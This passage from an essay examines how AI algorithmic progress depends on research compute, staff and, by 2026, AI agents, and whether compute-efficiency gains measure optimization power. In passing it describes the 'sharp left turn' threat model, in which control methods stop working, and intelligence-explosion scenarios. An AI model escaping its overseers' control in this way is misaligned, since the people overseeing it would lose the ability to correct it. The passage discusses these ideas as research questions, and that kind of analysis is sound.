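In the first row, effort can at most double, however many researchers the company adds, because they all need the same chips for their experiments. The same limit would apply to AI systems doing researchers' work.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to weigh the inputs without knowing $\sigma$. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the last dollar spent on researchers buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on chips. Under that assumption, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the input grows by 1 percent. They cite estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, that total staff at the leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year, and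 that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Taking 2.5-fold for staff, research effort grows by

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2.5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.3 = 1.10$$

in logarithms, or 3.0-fold a year. Staff contribute 28 percent of that growth and compute 72 percent. This is a crude sum, since the staff count includes people who do no research and the chip figure covers every use of AI chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also settle on about 3-fold, which is roughly the rate at which Ho and colleagues found recipes improving. On these figures, developers kept recipe progress steady only by tripling research effort every year.

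### What OpenAI spent on experiments

The best public evidence on research compute concerns OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, documents that OpenAI showed to investors listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion and the total for research and development, including training compute, at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025.

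Those final runs cost around $500 million, or 10 percent of the total. The other 90 percent went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The largest uncertainty is the cost of GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, but even the high figure is about a quarter of the $5 billion total.

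Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year, and at 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments than OpenAI, because a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally.

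These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ. Research leaves chips idle more often, between runs and after failed jobs, so a dollar spent on research compute buys fewer operations. Some of the 90 percent also went to work other than finding better recipes. Still, the final runs that the usual estimates count were a small part of OpenAI's spending on development compute.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

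An individual idea can take very little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper reported it.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the published experiments |
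|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's memory over many chips) | 2019 | negligible |
| Rotary word-order encoding | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |

Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these, like ZeRO, carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. The experiments do need many chips at once for a short time. The ZeRO experiments used hardware about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

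Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a legal cap on compute would have allowed. A cap at GPT-2's training compute or at eight H100 chips, the hardware used in the NanoGPT speedrun, would each have allowed about half. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow recipe progress dramatically. This result is inconvenient for Barnett, who works at MIRI and thinks safety is worth some slowdown in AI progress.

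His count treats all innovations as equally valuable, though. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in language models to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and the published experiments for the rule used about 2,600 times as much compute as those for the transformer. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the transformer experiments and blocked the Chinchilla ones. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold yearly fall in the price of compute. If that continues, the median innovation will use $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, and a fixed cap would then block far more innovations.

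The figures are also lower bounds on the compute researchers used. All 36 innovations together come to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly 40 percent of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp alone. If finding a recipe took only the published experiments, the search would use less compute than one large training run, yet OpenAI spent nine times as much on other development work as on its final runs. Part of the difference must be failed experiments and tests of whether published ideas still work at scale, which Barnett could not count.

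### Why one dataset gives two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ directly from the choices that companies made. They collected headcounts, pay, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which gave them 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, its compute per researcher follows

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

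where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The slope shows how strongly companies shift towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to staff. They found a slope of 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much of it per researcher. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the company's current models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments the company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well small tests predict large ones. The estimate of $\sigma$ then falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra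 experiments.

Both estimates come from the same history, in which staff made up a shrinking share of research spending. Each computing operation became much cheaper relative to pay. If researchers need operations, the price fell and companies bought so much more that compute took a larger share of the budget, as happens when compute can replace staff. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, the price rose, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies then spent a larger share of the budget on experiments even though they had become more expensive, as happens when experiments have no good substitute.

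Adding training compute to the equation changed the slope completely, which counts against the first version, because the slope should stay the same if that version is correct. The first estimate also falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. A value of 0.89 would make the inputs mild complements.

The second version looks steadier, with estimates between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check, but its data are worse. Outsiders don't know how much research compute each company used each year, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI is much higher, which wouldn't affect the slope if the ratio had stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over the decade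 would. Whitfill and Wu say their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

Companies also choose staff and compute together, based on their own plans, which is a problem related to Whitfill's objection to the language-model estimates. Using local wages as an instrument for pay hardly changed either result, so the data don't settle the value of $\sigma$.

### Scarce ideas or scarce tests

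On one reading, good ideas are the scarce input and compute is only needed to confirm them. The transformer supports this reading. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight chips, which many university groups could have afforded, so a shortage of compute can't explain why nobody found the design sooner. Half of Barnett's list also supports this reading. If it is right, most of the credit for a recipe belongs to the people who thought of it, and a large experiment budget mainly speeds up their work.

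On the other reading, researchers have plenty of plausible ideas and need compute to find out which ones work. The Chinchilla rule is the clearest example, since its gain, like that of other scale-dependent innovations, hardly shows in small experiments. On this view, OpenAI's experiments mostly showed which ideas to drop, and a follower can learn much of that without running the experiments itself.

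An episode in August 2026 also supports the second reading. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its new model Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, while other models gained enough chips to offset about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. If ideas had been the bottleneck, more of those chips would have stood idle. However, a week of substitution doesn't show that the replacement experiments were equally valuable.

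The balance may have shifted over time, since the innovations on Barnett's list that needed little compute are mostly the older ones. Developers' choices may also explain why recent ideas need so much compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that while compute keeps growing, companies have no reason to look for recipes that make the best use of small training runs. If compute stayed scarce, they might look for such recipes and find them.

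Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly vary the staff and compute they give each team and measure how much progress each team makes. Because that is expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, ideas would be the scarce input.

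### What AI systems now contribute

Almost all estimates of algorithmic progress cover years in which AI did little research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025 and call 2024 a borderline case. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaEvolve had found improvements that cut the training time of its language models by 1 percent.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that the AI did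 at least large portions of a task under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic rated itself, using internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two problems the company acknowledges with such measurements, the lack of a standard method and the risk of letting AI judge work that AI produced. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss, but the exact level means little until someone outside the company applies the same scale.

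OpenAI found that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. For comparison, METR valued speedrun contributors' time at about $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI also said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

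The same document contains evidence that people are still essential. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot, so the record can't be credited to agents alone.

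AI seems to have increased the pace of research less than the amount of work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. The two estimates can be consistent. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort and $\sigma$ is about 1, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by only $4^{1/3}$, or 1.6-fold. The 4-fold figure is also probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, warns that staff surveys of this kind rarely give calibrated answers.

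Cunningham and colleagues used the 4-fold figure to ask whether AI progress could already speed up without any growth in human labour or training compute. They measured capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. In its data, a 1 percent gain in effective compute raises the index by about 0.065 points. Since recipe efficiency and research effort have grown at the same rate, each 1 percent gain in efficiency must yield about 1 percent more research effort for progress to sustain itself. That requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

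The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if productivity rose 4-fold over that period, each point added only about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, though they expect the return per point to be rising. They warn that this may already have changed, because OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

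Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents searched for ways to train faster in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at a roughly steady cost. The agents may have run out of easy improvements. The published curve comes from a single agent run on a single task, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but in this case spending more on AI labour did not replace people.

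### What a human share would have to mean

The 2026 figures allow several definitions of the human share, and they give very different results.

| Definition | Human share in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Workdays of effort at OpenAI | 24% |
| Work at Anthropic that the AI does not lead | 74% |
| Setting of research priorities at OpenAI | nearly all |
| Share of research spending | not published |

The first row treats an agent's hour as equal to a researcher's, which nobody believes. The last row is one part of a measure from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than people. That share would be easy to follow over time, but it can't separate compute from AI, because a company's spending on chips rises both when it runs larger experiments and when it replaces staff with AI.

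Even if we had the correct share of tasks done by AI, we would know little about how much people matter. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks are complements, and the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work at Anthropic instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. With 90 percent of the work done instantly, it would go 10 times as fast, and its speed would depend entirely on the remaining 10 percent.

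A more useful definition of an input's contribution is how much slower recipes would improve without it if the other inputs stayed the same. Anthropic estimates that AI speeds up its research less than twofold, so without AI the research would run at more than half its current speed, and AI's contribution is below 50 percent. Without people to set priorities and rescue stalled tasks, progress in 2026 would probably have been close to zero, and nobody could have tested a new recipe without compute for experiments. These losses overlap, as do the losses from removing compute or better recipes, so they can't be added up as shares.

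For gains up to 2023, the question is mainly how far people could have got with less compute. For newer gains, the question is how much worse the recipe would be if agents made the researchers' decisions with the same budget. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared such decisions directly and found that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than the company's human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and making one good decision is easier than directing a research programme for months.

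## Whether an efficiency gain measures optimization power

A compute-efficiency gain measures how good a recipe is, but not necessarily how strong the search for it was. People and AI agents in the research loop search by picking one recipe out of a vast number of possible ones, and writers on AI call the strength of a search its optimization power. They use the term for the improbability of the result, the effort behind it and the number of steps in the search, which can differ enormously.

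### Improbability in bits

The most exact definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when nobody is steering. Optimization power is then

$$-\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as the one reached})$$

A result takes 1 bit of optimization power if half of all outcomes are at least as good, and about 20 bits if only one in a million is. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because interesting results are so improbable. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

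Ranking recipes is fairly easy, because a better recipe needs less compute to reach a given loss. Choosing a baseline is harder. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, treats the baseline as an explicit assumption. It can describe what would happen if nobody acted, or if some default action were taken.

For recipes, these two choices give very different answers. If nobody acts, the developer keeps the old recipe, so the probability of anything better is zero and even a 1 percent improvement is worth infinitely many bits. If the default action is to write training code at random, almost no program would train anything, so the LSTM recipe of 2012 already scores very high. If the default is to pick at random from the changes an experienced engineer would consider, a good idea might be worth 5 or 10 bits.

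Yudkowsky describes a related problem, which is that people give little credit to a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it, because their own ability sets the baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun has an example, which Byrnes mentions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the library the code uses, made training 9 percent faster in 2024. This took the contestants almost no bits of optimization, but the engineers who wrote the new version may have searched for a long time to find the improvements.

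Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact optimization powers for most real problems. He offers the definition as an ideal for judging cruder measures, and a compute-efficiency gain is one of those.

### Power and effort

One early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. Both points are correct. Suppose a recipe is one in a million, so that finding it is worth 20 bits. Someone who tests recipes at random needs about a million training runs to find one that good. A researcher whose experiments each rule out half the remaining candidates needs 20 runs, and one who works out the answer from theory needs a single run to confirm it. All three score 20 bits. Luck can also raise the score, since one random draw in a thousand scores about 10 bits.

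Another commenter thought that finding the highest of many peaks takes a more powerful optimizer than climbing a single hill, even if both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this was about effort, which he was not trying to measure. Effort depends on the searcher, since a search that fails on one problem may succeed immediately on another. A later commenter made the same distinction, saying that outsiders can observe power from results, whereas effort is closer to a count of the resources a search uses, such as the number of training epochs times the resources used per epoch.

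A compute-efficiency gain measures results, so it can be evidence of optimization power, but it is a poor measure of effort. The transformer gave a far larger gain than the Chinchilla rule, yet its published experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute that Chinchilla's did.

A third comment asked what separates optimization power from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to credit researchers. Suppose two companies pick recipes to test at random, and each keeps its best one. If the first can afford 10 trials and the second 1,000, the first reaches 4.2 bits of optimization power on average and the second 10.8, although neither has any research skill.

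Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, so any measure of it has to account for the resources used. Dividing by them is difficult. In a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, MinibearRex's (2012) repost of the essay, Richard Kennaway asked whether power should be a rate, in bits per second. He then pointed out that such a rate would rise with clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

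Bits per trial isn't a fair measure either. Both companies in the example are guessing, but the poorer one gets 0.42 bits per trial and the richer one about 0.011, so the poorer one looks 39 times as efficient. This happens because the bits from random search grow only with the logarithm of the number of trials. A fair method would compare the number of random trials needed to match each company's result with the number it ran, which requires knowing the baseline distribution.

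### Bostrom's relation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" for the effort. He wants to know how quickly an AI system might become more intelligent, and he writes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is optimization power and $R$ is recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, explains $O$ as the effort that goes into the problem and $R$ as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort.

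*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. But according to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bostrom presents his equations as "intended for illustration only" and treats one-dimensional intelligence as a simplifying assumption.

If recipe efficiency takes the place of intelligence, a compute-efficiency gain provides a unit for only the left side of the equation. A 3-fold gain per year could come from a small effort on an easy problem or a huge effort on a hard one, so saying anything about $O$ requires a separate measurement of effort, such as dollars or researchers' hours. Recalcitrance is then whatever number makes the equation balance, much like the residual in growth accounting.

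Even when effort is measured, the answer depends on the scale used to measure progress. In rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues, research effort and recipe efficiency both grow about 3-fold a year.

- If progress means the rise in the *logarithm* of efficiency, it is the same every year. Effort has tripled each year, so recalcitrance must have tripled as well. After four years the problem is 81 times as hard.
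- If progress means the rise in efficiency itself, it goes from 1 to 3, then to 9, then to 27. The yearly increases of 2, 6 and 18 triple along with effort, so recalcitrance hasn't changed at all.

Both calculations are correct and use the same data, so whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on the scale used.

Benthall shows how much hangs on this. He splits optimization power into a part that the system contributes, which grows with its intelligence, and a constant part from outside, such as a team of researchers:

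$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

With constant recalcitrance $k$, intelligence grows exponentially, as in the intelligence explosion Bostrom's book describes. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of growth approaches a constant and there is no explosion. Benthall thinks rising recalcitrance is plausible because a system will make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for the rest. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of the system's own contribution as well as a record of past gains. For AI research that contribution was close to zero until about 2025, so the long history of recipe gains provides almost no evidence about which case holds.

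### Pope's count of steps

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, uses the term "optimization power" in another way in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it under control stop working. People who expect one often point to human evolution, in which natural selection changed our ancestors slowly for millions of years, and then human abilities increased greatly in a tiny fraction of that time.

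Pope thinks the analogy fails because nearly everything an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies. He conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. Learning within a lifetime therefore had billions of times more optimization power than evolution. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture could change about 100,000 times as fast as genes. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's critique, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope describes this as a sudden release of about nine orders of magnitude of better-used optimization power.

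The billions are a count of brain updates, from which we can infer little about bits. The 1.2 billion updates would be worth about 31 bits if each were a random guess and the brain kept the best one, but 1.2 billion bits if each independently settled one yes-or-no question correctly. Pope's argument doesn't need the exact figure, because he only has to show that learning within a lifetime was much faster than evolution, but his ratio can't be read as a ratio of results.

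Pope gives an example himself in which a count of operations misleads. Model-agnostic meta-learning, a method for training networks that adapt quickly to new tasks, used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* suggested something similar about evolution. As organisms became more complex, generations grew longer and populations smaller, so evolution performed less computation, yet intelligence probably rose faster. (Another reader replied that selection for intelligence may have changed in the meantime.)

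Pope's count can be applied to AI research by substituting gradient descent for the brain and the research loop for evolution. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' training runs lasted 250,000 steps. If each run counts as one step of the research loop, gradient descent had 250,000 times the researchers' optimization power. That ratio would be the same whether the researchers were testing excellent ideas or useless ones.

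Pope rejects the comparison between programmers and evolution for a different reason. He argues that the causes behind a programmer's choice of optimizer have almost nothing in common with the causes behind evolution's. He also thinks AI developers don't split their resources the way evolution did. In 2023 he doubted that OpenAI had used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final run. Epoch AI later estimated that final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. That seems to conflict with Pope's view, although the estimate covers the whole company and not one model.

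Small experiments make the count of operations even less informative. OpenAI reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A developer can therefore test thousands of small variants with the compute of one final run. The research loop then takes thousands of steps using the same number of operations as the final run, which is a single step.

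### When gain and bits come apart

Suppose that half of all candidate recipes need a tenth of the reference recipe's compute. Picking one of these gives a 10-fold efficiency gain but takes only 1 bit of optimization power. Now suppose instead that only one candidate in a million beats the reference by 1.1-fold or more. Finding that recipe takes about 20 bits, even though the gain is much smaller. Random testing would need about a million trials to find it, compared with about two in the first case.

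Both cases are plausible. A company that uses a badly outdated recipe is close to the first, because almost any modern recipe would be a large improvement. A team refining a recipe that thousands of people have already tuned is closer to the second.

To convert an efficiency gain into bits, we need to know what share of recipes do at least that well. The closest thing to such a distribution for language models comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Only a tenth of models are at least as efficient as one at the 90th percentile, so picking such a model counts as $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits. If the distribution of log efficiency is symmetric, that model is $\sqrt{41}$, or about 6.4, times as efficient as the median.

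On the hardest MATH problems, the difference is 186-fold, and the same 3.3 bits come with a 13.6-fold advantage over the median. So the same number of bits goes with two quite different gains, even within one study.

Converting scores into compute adds uncertainty to the gain but not to the bits. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues fitted, a 41-fold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of 1.27 in log-odds. With the slope of 0.47 that they found for large models, the same difference in scores would correspond to about a 530-fold difference in compute. The order of the models would not change, so the bits would stay at 3.3.

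The baseline for the 3.3 bits is other models from leading developers, who had already searched for good recipes and mostly published the ones that worked. The bits therefore measure how unusual a recipe is among successful ones. Including the earlier search would mean adding the bits for reaching a publishable recipe at all, and nobody records the failures needed to calculate them.

Better recipes don't explain the whole spread either. Mertens and colleagues list specialisation in one field and fine-tuning among the possible causes, and errors in the compute figures must also contribute. If errors made up half of the variance in log efficiency, a model that looks 6.4 times as efficient as the median would on average be only about 2.5 times as efficient ($6.4^{0.5} \approx 2.5$).

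A table of every possible design would avoid the problem of missing failures. NAS-Bench-101, a public dataset for research on automated network design, is such a table for one restricted family of small image classifiers. It gives the accuracy of every network in the family after training, so anyone can count how many are at least as accurate as a given design and calculate optimization power directly instead of estimating it.

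Even there, the number depends on which designs the makers included. In a table of 1,024 designs, the best one always scores 10 bits, however small its lead. Adding another 1,024 useless designs raises its score to 11 bits, though it classifies images no better than before. The family also consists of networks that people built from components already known to work, with the rest of the recipe fixed. The table can show how well an automated search does within the family, but researchers did an unknown amount of searching before they chose that family.

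### When the gain is a fair proxy

There is still a good case for using the efficiency gain, because it measures what the search achieved, which developers care about more than how improbable the result was. It also puts very different improvements on one scale. A new optimizer and a better rule for choosing model size both reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, and anyone with enough compute can check by how much. Measuring optimization power in bits requires a baseline that nobody has measured for language models, and reasonable people could disagree about it by hundreds of bits.

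The gain ranks recipes in the same order as optimization power does, provided both use the same baseline, performance level and compute. Every recipe that reaches a gain of 5 also reaches a gain of 3, so a gain of 5 is worth at least as many bits, but the gain alone doesn't show how many more.

There is one distribution under which it can show even that. Suppose the share of recipes with a gain of at least $g$ falls as a power of $g$:

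$$P(G \ge g) = g^{-k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{bits} = k \log_2 g$$

Every doubling of efficiency then corresponds to the same number of bits, $k$. A 3-fold gain corresponds to 1.6 bits if $k$ is 1 and 4.8 bits if $k$ is 3. Nobody has measured $k$, which a forecaster would need to convert compute-efficiency gains into optimization power, and there is no particular reason why recipes should follow this formula.

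Two more conditions must hold before a series of efficiency gains can stand in for a series of bits. The first is that every gain is measured against the same reference recipe, since otherwise the gains aren't comparable from year to year. But a fixed recipe keeps crediting researchers with ideas that have become standard practice. After 2022, following the Chinchilla rule took no searching, yet it still contributes to every gain measured against a 2020 recipe. The fair baseline for last year's researchers is what everyone already knew at the start of that year.

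The other condition is a fixed amount of training compute. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as models grow, so optimization power measured against an old reference would appear to rise every year even if researchers made no new improvements.

### Byrnes's two schools

The gain from further searching depends on how close the field is to the best possible recipe. Byrnes's essay describes an older debate about this. One school of thought, which he loosely associates with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem very quickly get close to the efficiency ceiling for their data and hardware, apart from occasional changes of paradigm. The other holds that there are a great many possible improvements, which would take many thousands of person-years to find and together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

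The difference can be expressed in bits. The two distributions below are symmetric in logarithms and fit the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues measured. In one, the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve, so the gain has no upper limit. In the other, the logarithm is spread evenly, and the gain cannot exceed about 10 times the median.

| Share of recipes at least as good | Bits | Gain over the median, no ceiling | Gain over the median, ceiling |
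|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 29 | 9.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 88 | 10.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 980 | 10.2 |

The two are indistinguishable up to the 90th percentile. Beyond it, another 10 bits of searching, from one in a thousand to one in a million, raises efficiency 11-fold without a ceiling and by less than 1 percent with one. If there is a ceiling, researchers could apply a great deal of optimization power and still produce only a long run of small gains. If there isn't, small gains would more likely mean that researchers weren't searching very hard, or very well.

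Byrnes leans towards the first school and thinks language models support it. His 10-fold estimate for the core learning algorithm since 2018 is small compared with the money and talent that went into the search. Some of the gains he puts in other categories also have a limit. No training run can use more than 100 percent of a chip's peak speed, and MegaScale reached 55 percent, which leaves room for at most another 1.8-fold gain. No number format can go below one bit.

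Benthall reached a similar conclusion in 2017 using a simplified model of a system that makes predictions by Bayesian inference. Such a system can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or faster than its hardware allows, so gains from accuracy and speed are both limited. Gains from better data have no such limit in his model, but the system has to collect that data. This fits Byrnes's version of the first school, in which the ceiling applies only for given data, but it doesn't settle how far better data can raise the ceiling.

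The first school has trouble explaining the 41-fold spread. If everyone soon gets close to the ceiling, models that leading developers release at around the same time should turn compute into scores about equally well. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the spread may mean there is still a lot of room for better model design. A defender of the first school could reply that much of the spread comes from specialisation and errors in the data, or that the least efficient models were never meant to be efficient. The study's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

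Byrnes cares about the debate because he expects language models to give way one day to a different kind of AI that needs little compute to train and doesn't depend on training data for its abilities. If the first school is right, developers of such a system would reach its efficiency ceiling very soon after getting it working, and he expects a sudden jump to superintelligence. He puts "a big 'if'" on his reading of the history and doesn't regard the analogy as strong evidence. He names image classifiers as a case that might give a different picture, but he hadn't checked.
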